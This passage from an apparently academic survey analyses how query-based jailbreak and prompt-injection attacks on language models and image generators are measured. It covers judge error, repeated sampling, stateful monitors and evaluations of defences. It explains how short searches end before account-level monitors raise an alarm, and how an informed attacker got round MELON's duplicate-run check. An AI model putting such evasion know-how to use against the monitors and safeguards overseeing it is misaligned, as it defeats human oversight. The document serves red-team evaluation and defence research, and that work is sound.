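$Q_0$ includes queries on earlier targets if the attacker reuses what they revealed, for example by keeping a memory of successful prompts. It also includes queries used to copy the target before attacking it. Suya and colleagues mention a method that needs at least 4 million queries to reconstruct classifiers of small colour photographs. The attacker makes these initial queries only once, so the number of queries per success depends on how many targets follow, as it does in amortised search.

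Work on other models uses no queries to the target, but it can account for most of an attack's apparent efficiency. ODS-RGF, an attack on image classifiers, used four local models and averaged 1,242 queries. Its developers compared it with the Square Attack, which used no local models and averaged 2,317. Suya and colleagues gave the Square Attack the same four models. They first used the models to make altered images, then ran the Square Attack only on the images that failed to fool the target. Its average fell to 117 queries, less than a tenth of the ODS-RGF average.

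Local computing time matters too. In another of their tests, one transfer attack did slightly worse than another after the same number of steps, but it did better when both ran for 30 minutes because each of its steps took about half as long. An attacker with plenty of computing time and few queries would use more computing to save queries, and a query count alone doesn't show how much extra computing was used this way.

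A count of queries to the target leaves out the separate cost of calls to the judge. That omission is reasonable for CLIP, the scorer Zhang and colleagues use, because an attacker can run it privately at little cost. If the scorer is a commercial language model, however, each query to the target may require a second paid request, which also sends the material to a second company.

The judge's mistakes also affect the count. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the expected success rate that a judge records when the true rate is $\alpha$:

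$$\mathbb{E}[\text{recorded rate}] = \mathrm{TPR}\,\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\,(1-\alpha).$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures it wrongly records as successes. In the paper's example, two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The recorded success rates are still 46% and 60%, because the judge's TPR and FPR differ between the two systems.

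A search that stops at the first recorded success will also seem faster if the judge raises false alarms. Suppose each query has a 2% chance of real success, and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%. The judge then records a success on 6.7% of queries, so the search stops after about 15 queries on average, compared with 50 under a perfect judge. About 73% of the recorded successes are false.

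### Sampling the same prompt again

Because a generator's output varies from run to run, an attacker can make progress by sending the same prompt again. Each run is a query, but some studies count the prompt once and report only its best result.

Chouldechova and colleagues found that a comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 used success rates that measured different things. Generation Exploitation, with a reported success rate of 89%, drew eight responses from each of 49 combinations of sampling settings and kept the best of the 392. GCG, with a reported rate of 31%, optimised a suffix and received a single response at the end. Even a prompt with a 1% chance of success on each run will succeed at least once in 392 runs about 98% of the time.

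The best-of-many success rate depends on both the average chance of success and how that chance varies between prompts. When Chouldechova and colleagues raised the temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, the average chance per run stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. The best-of-49 rate rose, however, because many prompts went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

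Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each at a high temperature, and recorded at least one success for 83% of them. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 attacks on this model and less than 60% for most of the others, although its judge was not identical. They therefore recommend that anyone who reports a new attack's success over many attempts show that it beats simply repeating the unmodified request. The 83% figure overstates the danger because some of the requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps.

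Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, treat the problem as dividing a budget between improving a prompt and sampling responses to it. They ran five attacks on four small open models with 100 harmful requests, saved the prompt from every step, and sampled many responses to each. They could then work out what any division of the budget would have achieved.

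One optimisation step took between 35 and 392 times as much computation as sampling one more response, depending on the attack. Shifting computation from optimisation to sampling raised success by up to 37 percentage points without increasing total computation. This shift also changed which model looked safer. With one response per request, GCG succeeded on 20% of requests to Gemma 3 1B and 37% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B. With 50 responses per request, it succeeded on 87% and 79%, respectively.

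Much of the optimisation achieved little. Only GCG, and to a lesser extent PAIR, in which a language model rewrites the prompt, consistently produced prompts that worked better than the ones they started from. The success of some attacks may therefore come mostly from the number of responses they draw. (On two of the models, the handwritten starting prompts of a third attack, AutoDAN, already worked so well that there was little room for improvement.)

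These figures measure computation, and they would be different for an outsider who pays per query. Each new response from the target is a query, while optimisation on a local model needs none, so sampling can be the expensive part. Repeated sampling also has diminishing returns, because some requests are much harder than others. Without any attack, sampling 50 responses succeeded for 46% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B, and sampling 1,000 succeeded for only 65%.

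Repeated failed attacks are also weak evidence of safety when the query budget is small. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines how much a single test can show about rare model failures, and notes earlier warnings that small evaluations give wide confidence intervals. If 49 independent runs of one prompt all fail, its true success rate could still be as high as 5.9% at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, sending the prompt 1,000 times would succeed about 59 times.

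### When a surrogate can save queries

If $K$ of 49 candidates succeed, the formula from the previous section puts the first success in random order at query $50/(K+1)$ on average. (The $K$ successes divide the failures into $K+1$ groups of equal average size, and the tester has to get through one group first.)

A search that starts with five random queries can't use its surrogate until the sixth. The table compares random order with the best case for such a search, in which the surrogate always picks a working prompt on its first attempt.

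| Working prompts, $K$ | Average queries, random order | Success within five random queries | Average queries, perfect surrogate from the sixth | Largest possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 10% | 5.7 | 19.3 |
| 2 | 16.7 | 20% | 5.4 | 11.3 |
| 4 | 10 | 36% | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 70% | 3.6 | 0.9 |

With ten working prompts in the pool, even a perfect surrogate saves less than one query on average, because 70% of searches end before the surrogate is used. Zhang and colleagues report averages of 4 or 5 queries against image filters, which is about what trying prompts in random order would give if each pool contained ten working prompts.

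A surrogate can save many queries only if successes are rare, but rare successes are also harder to predict. If only one prompt works, the five initial queries usually all fail. If they return pictures with different scores, the surrogate may learn which kinds of prompt come closer to working. If it can then correctly rule out half of the remaining 44 candidates, the tester needs 11.5 more queries on average instead of 22.5. If all five queries were blocked, the surrogate has almost no basis for ruling anything out.

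Random outputs lower the chance of an early success. If each of ten working prompts succeeds on only 30% of runs, the chance of a success within five random queries falls from 70% to 27%. The surrogate then has more opportunity to help, but its data are noisier because working prompts fail on most runs.

The base rate also depends on how specific the goal is. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) point out in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who wants any misclassified picture from a classifier with 92% accuracy needs to try only about 13 random pictures. Their attacks took thousands of queries to force a particular label on a particular picture. A red team that accepts any failure should likewise expect to need far fewer queries than one with a fixed target, even with the same search method.

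### A query can reveal the search

Every query also gives the operator evidence of the attack. Attackers often send many similar inputs as they search, so the operator can look for suspicious sequences even when each input appears harmless.

Chen and colleagues built an early defence of this kind for image classifiers. A neural network turns each picture into 256 numbers, with similar pictures close together, and the system stores these numbers for each account. When a new picture arrives, the system measures its average distance from the 50 nearest stored pictures. If that distance is below a threshold, the system records a detection, the operator cancels the account, and the attacker has to open another. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary training pictures would trigger a detection.

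The boundary attack starts from a picture that already gets the label the attacker wants and gradually moves it towards the original. In testing, it always succeeded, but took about 14,700 queries and triggered 288 detections. That is one detection for every 51 queries, the highest rate possible for a system that needs 50 stored pictures before it can detect an attack.

A hybrid attack, which trained a substitute model on the target's outputs, made 8,192 queries and triggered 82 detections per run, but succeeded only 14% of the time. Counting the failed runs, each success took about 58,500 queries and triggered about 590 detections. The hybrid attack was therefore detected more often per success than the other attack, even though it had the easier goal of producing any wrong label instead of a chosen one.

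These results are old and come from small images and classifiers that returned only a label. They also show a limit of the detector's design that matters more now, which is that a search needing eight queries, or even 49, would end before the first alarm could be raised. Attacks that send the target no queries until the final attempt leave no sequence to detect. An operator could compare each query with fewer stored ones, but would then need a stricter similarity test to keep false alarms at 0.1%.

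An attack that uses few queries can still be easy to detect. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) compared four attacks on an image classifier. The Square Attack needed relatively few queries, but a detector that looked at fine patterns within single images could tell its results from ordinary images almost perfectly. Panebianco and colleagues' own attack took more queries, and the same detector did no better than chance against it. They also note that attackers have found ways to evade monitoring of query sequences, so such monitoring makes a search harder but doesn't rule it out.

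For generators, the best evidence comes from language models. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who split one harmful computer-security task across many accounts. The monitor scores each request for suspicion and groups it with similar requests from all users. When a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model reads the relevant conversations together and decides whether to refuse the new request.

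Brown and colleagues hid attacks in simulated traffic with 100 times as many harmless conversations as harmful ones. The new monitor caught 65.8% of the attacks while refusing something in 1.47% of the harmless conversations. A monitor that read each conversation separately caught 55% at the same false-alarm rate. When harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones by only ten to one, the new monitor caught 81% to 87% of the attacks, at false-alarm rates of 2.35% to 3.09%.

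Six testers with full knowledge of the monitor then attacked it for two months, using 1,159 user identities. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variations of an attack across sessions and accounts. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. A query-based search reuses variations in a similar way, although Brown and colleagues tested neither image generators nor searches guided by a surrogate. A search of eight varied prompts would also leave the monitor far less material to compare than two months of attacks. An attacker who hid the task well enough could still complete part of it.

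### What defenders can change, and who pays

Account-level monitoring works best against long searches, but honest users can look like attackers. Someone who wants a better picture of a garden may send twenty versions of the same prompt. Chen and colleagues set their threshold using unrelated pictures, so their 0.1% false-alarm rate probably underestimates the rate for users who refine their requests. Even a user who sent 1,000 unrelated pictures would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, if false alarms were independent. An operator can respond to an alarm with a closer check instead of a ban, so that a mistake does less harm.

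Comparing users with one another finds attacks that no single account reveals, but it exposes more people to error and inspection. At Brown and colleagues' rate of 1.47%, a service with ten million harmless conversations would refuse something in 147,000 of them. The monitor added little delay to about 99% of requests, and most of the waiting occurred in the remaining 1%. Chen and colleagues estimated that storing past queries would cost at most $0.14 a month for a user who constantly sent the maximum number of pictures. The loss of privacy is a larger problem than the storage cost, because the operator has to keep a record of what people asked for.

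Operators can also delay a ban so that the attacker can't tell which query caused it. Chen and colleagues describe a schedule that does this while giving the attacker at most 10% more queries. But an honest user banned by mistake can't tell what went wrong either.

Rate limits and fees make long searches slow or expensive but hardly affect short ones. With a limit of 100 queries a day, the boundary attack would take 147 days, while a search of eight queries would finish on the first day. At the price of $1.50 per 1,000 queries that Chen and colleagues quote from 2019, the boundary attack would cost about $22 and the short search about one cent. A limit low enough to stop the short search would make the product useless for most customers, starting with people who generate many pictures for their work.

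Less informative refusals give an attacker's search less feedback. On image classifiers, Suya and colleagues report that the best attack that sees only labels succeeds about 20% of the time within 10,000 queries, compared with nearly 100% when attackers see all the scores. The effect on guarded generators may be smaller, because a search can work when each query returns only a picture or a block. Yang and colleagues' attack, for example, needed more queries with only pass-or-fail feedback but still succeeded for most targets. Vague refusals also deny honest users the explanation that would help them correct a harmless request. These users may guess at new wordings, producing the kind of query sequence that account-level monitoring is designed to detect. Operators could reserve detailed reasons for developers with verified accounts, but ordinary users would still get the vague message.

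Rapid patching means blocking a successful prompt soon after the operator discovers it. The base-rate formula suggests that this achieves little if the patch covers only one prompt. In a pool of 49 with ten working prompts, blocking one raises the average for a random search from 4.5 queries to 5. Blocking one of the last two raises it from 16.7 to 25, and blocking the last one makes the search fail. A patch therefore needs to cover all the prompts that work for the same reason. But a broader patch is more likely to block innocent requests, and patching quickly leaves less time to test for that. An operator can measure how often this happens by replaying a sample of permitted requests before each patch goes live, though this leaves the weakness open a little longer.

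## How the results compare with attacks designed around a known defence

A search that treats every defence alike can miss a weakness obvious to someone who knows how the defence works. To measure how much that knowledge helps, an experimenter would run the same search twice against the same target with the same budget, and describe the defence to the attacker only the second time. The closest thing to this experiment is a single pair of results from Nasr and colleagues, but they were mainly testing whether published defences for language models withstand a determined attacker.

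### Twelve defences and four families of attack

Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences. Some are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden content out of a model. Others are meant to stop prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in material the model reads for the user, such as an email.

Three of the twelve defences change the prompt, for example by marking which text the model should trust. Three train the model on examples of attacks. Four are separate detectors that screen text for attacks, and two run a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about. None protects an image generator.

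The attacks all follow the same loop. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores the target's responses, and uses the most promising candidates to update how it proposes the next ones. The four families differ mainly in how they propose candidates. One follows gradients, one retrains a language model by reinforcement learning, one has a language model rewrite earlier candidates in an evolutionary search, and one relies on people. The loop resembles Bayesian search without a surrogate model to predict scores, so the attacker has to query the target to score each candidate.

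The attackers had generous resources. The reinforcement learning attack used an unreleased model with no safety training and ran 32 sessions of five attempts per case. The evolutionary search used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write candidates and a second language model to score the results, with up to 800 queries per case. The human contest had more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Nasr and colleagues did not limit computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence works, not how much effort is needed to break it.

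The attacks designed around a known defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the papers that introduced those defences had mostly reported success rates near zero. For example, fixed attacks reportedly succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, while a search-based attack succeeded 96% of the time.

The results also depend on the model behind the defence. The table gives success rates on AgentDojo, a set of tests for AI agents that use tools. The first figure in each cell is for a fixed attack included in the tests, and the second is for the search.

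| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30%, 100% | 0%, 75% | 35%, 100% |
| Spotlighting (marks trusted text) | 28%, 99% | 0%, 47% | 28%, 99% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0%, 71% | 0%, 49% | 1%, 61% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28%, 90% | 0%, 56% | 33%, 82% |
| MELON (secret check) | 0%, 89% | 0%, 71% | 23%, 95% |

On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeds, even without a defence, so it cannot show whether a defence works. Against the search, Spotlighting makes almost no difference on Gemini or Llama, but it lowers the success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. That drop does not fit the claim by Nasr and colleagues that defences based on prompting add no robustness. PIGuard helps on all three models, but it also cuts the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completes from 74% to 39%.

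Successful searches were often quick, with a median of 13 queries for undefended Gemini and 110 for GPT-5 Mini with MELON. These medians exclude failed cases, which each used all 800 queries. For GPT-5 Mini with MELON, the failures add about 327 queries per success.

### The same search with and without knowledge of MELON

MELON protects an agent by running it twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless instruction to summarise whatever the agent's tools returned. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the user's request cannot be the reason, so MELON flags the tool output as containing a hidden instruction.

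Without explicit knowledge of this mechanism, the search succeeded in 76% of cases on Llama 3.3 70B. Some of its candidates happened to trigger the forbidden action only in the first run. Nasr and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of MELON's paper and implementation. The search quickly found a way to write instructions that apply only while the agent works on the user's task, and its success rate rose to 95%.

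These results help to separate the two meanings of "adaptive". Against the same target, the fixed attack succeeded in 23% of cases, the search without knowledge of the defence in 76%, and the search with that knowledge in 95%. Making many attempts and learning from the responses added 53 percentage points, and knowing the defence added another 19. The effect of making more attempts can't be separated from the effect of learning from the responses, because the fixed attack made only one attempt per case.

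The 19-point difference is probably not due to chance. Nasr and colleagues used 80 cases from AgentDojo. If both versions of the attack ran on all 80, the uninformed one succeeded in about 61 and the informed one in about 76, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 29 points for the difference. The effect looks larger when measured by the share of attacks MELON stopped. The search always succeeded on undefended Llama, so MELON stopped 24% of attacks by the uninformed attacker but only 5% by the informed one.

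These two results give little information about query efficiency. The published median for MELON on Llama is 13 queries, and the matching 95% suggests that this figure comes from the informed search. If so, the informed attacker needed no more queries than against the undefended model, where the median was 14. There is no corresponding figure for the uninformed search.

We also can't tell from one defence how much knowing the defence helps an attacker in general. MELON depends on a single rule, and anyone who learns the rule can see how to get round it. Learning that a model has had extra safety training doesn't reveal a similar workaround, so it may help an attacker less. In the image-generator case study, knowing that the defence was inside the model gave the attacker an advantage of about ten points.

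Knowing the defence may help more when an uninformed search gets no partial successes to build on. The reinforcement learning attack on Data Sentinel, the other defence with a secret check, got uniformly low scores at first. Midway through training, the attacker found a few candidates that partly worked and then improved rapidly. This attacker had a description of the defence, and one without it might have run out of queries before finding anything. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) cites a more extreme case from research on image classifiers. Attacks became seven times less effective when attackers did not know how a system processed pictures before classifying them, but attacks designed around the processing easily overcame it.

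The skill and number of attackers can matter as much as knowledge of the defence. In the 29 scenarios that both the search and the human contestants attempted, the search succeeded in 69%. The contestants, who also did not know the defence, collectively succeeded in all 29, but this compares a large group of people with a single run of the search in each scenario. Three contestants individually attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two had lower success rates than the search.

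### A generic attack that learns from its target

Redesigning an attack for every defence takes expert work, which a strong enough generic attack would make unnecessary. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) present Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO) as a step towards such an attack in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*. In a version revised in October 2026, they report strong results against layered defences using the same method for each.

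IHO starts from the diffusion-model attack in *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM*, which did not learn from the target. IHO retrains the diffusion model on the target's responses in six cycles.

In each cycle, the program samples prompts for 60 harmful requests and sends them to the target. A judge, StrongREJECT, gives each response a score from 0 to 1. For each request, the program takes the best 3% or so of the prompts, provided they score at least 0.35, and pairs each of these with one of the worst. It then trains the diffusion model to prefer the better prompt $p^+$ to the worse prompt $p^-$ by minimising

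$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(p^+)}{\pi_0(p^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(p^-)}{\pi_0(p^-)}\right]\right).$$

Here $\pi$ is the model's current probability for a prompt, $\pi_0$ is its probability before training, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the better prompt gains probability relative to the worse one. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the model can move from its starting point. IHO has no surrogate to rank its candidates, so it uses what it learns only to train the model that generates them.

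The main test used 40 further requests, with 512 prompts for each. Limbach and colleagues counted a request as a success if at least one response scored above 0.8. They then rescored the results with a second judge, the HarmBench classifier, which was not used in training. The table compares IHO with the original diffusion attack on models with defences. LAT and CAT are two kinds of adversarial training, and Circuit Breakers trains a model so that its answers to harmful requests break down into nonsense.

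| Target | Original attack, StrongREJECT | IHO, StrongREJECT | Original attack, HarmBench | IHO, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | 25% | 72% | 50% | 60% |
| Circuit Breakers and a detector | 20% | 57% | 30% | 35% |
| Qwen 7B and a detector | 30% | 65% | 65% | 70% |
| LAT | 23% | 45% | 33% | 53% |
| CAT | 23% | 53% | 28% | 53% |

IHO nearly triples the success rate against Circuit Breakers with a detector when StrongREJECT is the judge, but the gain is 5 points, or two requests out of 40, when HarmBench is the judge. The evidence for progress against these layered defences therefore depends heavily on the judge. The gains against LAT and CAT are more convincing because they are 20 and 25 points even with HarmBench. Limbach and colleagues also chose several of IHO's settings through trials on four models, which included Circuit Breakers but not LAT or CAT.

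A human check gives another reason for caution. In a test with fewer attempts, the original diffusion attack succeeded on 36.7% of requests against Circuit Breakers, as scored by StrongREJECT. One of the researchers then read all 65 responses that StrongREJECT had flagged, without knowing which attack or defence had produced each one, and this review lowered the attack's success rate to 11.7%.

The most realistic target was GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial reasoning model with undisclosed defences, including a content classifier that blocks some requests. With 128 attempts per request, IHO succeeded on 85.0% of requests after training on GLM and 92.5% after training only on an open Qwen model. The original diffusion attack reached 27.5%, and Jailbreak-R1, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, reached 22.5%. If the test used the same 40 requests, the two versions of IHO differ by only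 three successes, so training on a different model may not be an advantage. The Qwen result still matters to an outsider because that version needed no training queries to GLM. Human labels lowered the estimated success rates, but Limbach and colleagues report that IHO's remained high.

The 512 test queries exclude those used for training. The settings for joint training list 15,360 samples, apparently per cycle. Six cycles would then take 92,160 queries, or 1,536 for each of the 60 training requests, which is three times the test budget. Sending that many queries to a commercial service also risks detection. OpenAI suspended the researchers' account during early experiments, even though they had a research grant for red teaming.

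The informed attack of Nasr and colleagues succeeded 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, compared with 72% for IHO. This 28-point gap does not reliably show how much knowing the defence helps, because the two studies used different requests and judges, and neither tested the attacks side by side. The gap also depends on the threshold for success. When Limbach and colleagues lowered it from 0.8 to 0.5, IHO reached 100% too. In addition, Nasr and colleagues scored their attempts partly with the target's token probabilities, which IHO does not need.

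IHO may also adapt to the defence during training. Attackers trained on models with weak defences did badly against robust models, and attackers trained on robust models did worse on weak ones. Someone who knew the type of defence could therefore choose a better model to train on, much as a transfer attacker can choose a better substitute. Djilani and colleagues found that, for image classifiers, hardened substitute models raised attack success against hardened targets by an average of 6.49 points.

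### Using surrogate search to find the attack itself

A program can also search for a defence-specific attack. In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) automate part of what experts do when they break a new defence for image classifiers. Experts often recombine familiar parts, so each candidate in the search is a complete attack rather than an image. It consists of an algorithm with its settings, a loss function to optimise, and possibly a change to the attacker's copy of the network, such as removing a layer that hides the gradients.

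The program scores an attack $a$ on $n$ pictures by

$$\mathrm{score}(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[c_i(a) - \lambda\, l_i(a)\big],$$

where $c_i(a)$ is 1 if the attack fools the classifier on picture $i$ and 0 if not. The second term uses the attack's loss $l_i(a)$ to break ties between attacks that fool the same number of pictures.

The search first tries each possible change to the network with a standard attack and keeps the best. It then fits a model called a Tree of Parzen Estimators to the scores of the attack configurations it has tried. Unlike a Gaussian process, this model does not predict a score directly. It estimates how common each configuration $\theta$ is among the best trials, $\ell(\theta)$, and among the rest, $g(\theta)$, and favours configurations with a high ratio

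$$\frac{\ell(\theta)}{g(\theta)}.$$

If a loss function appears in 60% of the best trials and 20% of the others, its ratio is 3. Under the method's assumptions, ranking configurations by this ratio gives the same order as ranking them by expected improvement.

Testing every configuration on every picture would take too long, so the program starts with a small sample of pictures. It keeps the best quarter of the configurations, doubles the number of pictures and tests again, repeating this until one attack remains. It then looks for another attack that works on the pictures where the first one failed.

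Yao and colleagues tested 24 defences and compared their tool with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four strong attacks. On ten of the models, the tool found between 3.0% and 50.8% more images that fooled the classifier than AutoAttack did. On the others, it was about as strong or slightly stronger. An old, weak attack defeated one defence because the detector missed it. An expert might not have tried that attack, but the tool's search did not favour newer ones.

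The search procedure is defence-agnostic, but each attack it produces is specific to one defence ($A_D$ in the earlier notation). Yao and colleagues call the defence unknown because no person has to understand it, but the program has full access to the model's implementation.

An outsider could not repeat this against a guarded generator. Removing a layer requires access to the network, and scoring a configuration requires running a whole attack. Testing 50 configurations on 20 requests with 50 queries each would take 50,000 queries. The tool can also use only the parts its designers supply. A language model can write attacks more freely, but Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among those their search found.

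### What a success or a failure proves

| Result | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A defence-agnostic attack succeeds | An attacker with the same access and budget can break the system without inside knowledge | Whether the defence does any good |
| A defence-agnostic attack fails | This attack did not work within this budget | Whether a better or better-informed attack would work |
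| A defence-aware attack succeeds | Someone who knows the design can break the system | How many queries an outsider would need |
| A defence-aware attack fails | The design resisted the attacks its testers thought of | Whether they missed a better one |

The first row depends on the judge being right and on the tester attacking the system as deployed, with all its defences on. In the human check of responses from Circuit Breakers, about two-thirds of the apparent successes turned out to be false. Even a real success shows a weakness in the system as a whole, and the defence may still be useful. With Spotlighting, GPT-5 Mini failed in 47% of cases, compared with 75% without a defence.

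The MELON results show that a failed search can prove little about a defence. The uninformed search failed in 24% of cases and the informed search in only 5%. If both ran on the same cases, the informed search succeeded in at least 79% of those where the uninformed search failed (19 of every 24). The human contest gave even less reason to trust a failed search, because people broke all nine of the scenarios, out of 29, where the search failed.

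How much a failure should reassure a tester depends on how good the attack is at finding weaknesses. Let $p$ be the probability, before the test, that an exploitable weakness exists, and let $s$ be the chance that the attack would find it. If the attack fails, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{weakness} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + 1 - p}.$$

Suppose $p$ is 50%. If the generic attack finds 80% of the weaknesses that an informed attack would find, which is the ratio between the two MELON results, a failure lowers the probability to 17%. If it finds only one in seven, a failure lowers the probability to 46%, so the test provides almost no information. For a new kind of defence, nobody knows $s$, and estimating it requires informed attacks on similar defences.

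A failed defence-aware attack is better evidence of robustness, but how much better depends on the testers' effort and imagination, as shown by the defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke. Djilani and colleagues found that classifiers hardened against AutoAttack, which uses the network's gradients, also resisted black-box attacks better. The success rate of one of the strongest transfer attacks fell from 87.39% to 2.17% against a hardened classifier from 2020. In this case, robustness against a well-informed attacker carried over to less informed ones, but the MELON results show that robustness against less informed attackers may not carry over to well-informed ones.

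### When an uninformed attacker is the right model

Kerckhoffs's principle is a rule for judging designs, but an operator may also need to know how many incidents to expect. Suppose attackers of type $j$ make up a group of size $n_j$, each has a chance $P_j$ of succeeding within a realistic number of queries, and a success does harm $h_j$. The expected harm is

$$H = \sum_j n_j\, P_j\, h_j.$$

If 10,000 casual attackers each have a 2% chance of success and five experts each have a 95% chance, the operator should expect about 200 successes by casual attackers and about five by experts. If every success does the same small amount of harm, such as producing one offensive picture, halving the casual attackers' chances prevents far more harm than stopping every expert.

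Nasr and colleagues accept part of this argument. They consider detectors useful against unsophisticated and opportunistic attackers, but limited as a defence. Their fixed attack, which reasonably approximates an attacker copying a known trick, succeeded in 30% of cases against undefended Gemini and in none when PIGuard was protecting it.

The human contest gives weaker support. In one scenario on Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning on, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. If attempts were independent, a person with five tries would succeed 44% of the time without MELON and 2% with it. But people's success rates also depend on who takes part and how hard they try. On five of six models, submissions succeeded more often with PromptGuard, another detector, than without it, though the detector is unlikely to have helped the attackers.

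The argument works best when harm adds up incident by incident and attackers work separately. It fails when one success could be catastrophic, because five experts are then enough. It also fails when experts share what they find. If a published prompt raises casual attackers' chances from 2% to 50%, expected successes rise from 200 to 5,000, even though they still know nothing about the defence.

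Tests with older tools can also underestimate what an uninformed attacker can do with few attempts. Against GLM-5.3-Flash, IHO trained on another company's model had a success rate of 92.5%, while the older Jailbreak-R1 had a success rate of 22.5%. Both had 128 attempts per request and no information about the defences. Operators who rely on such tests therefore need to repeat them as generic attacks improve.
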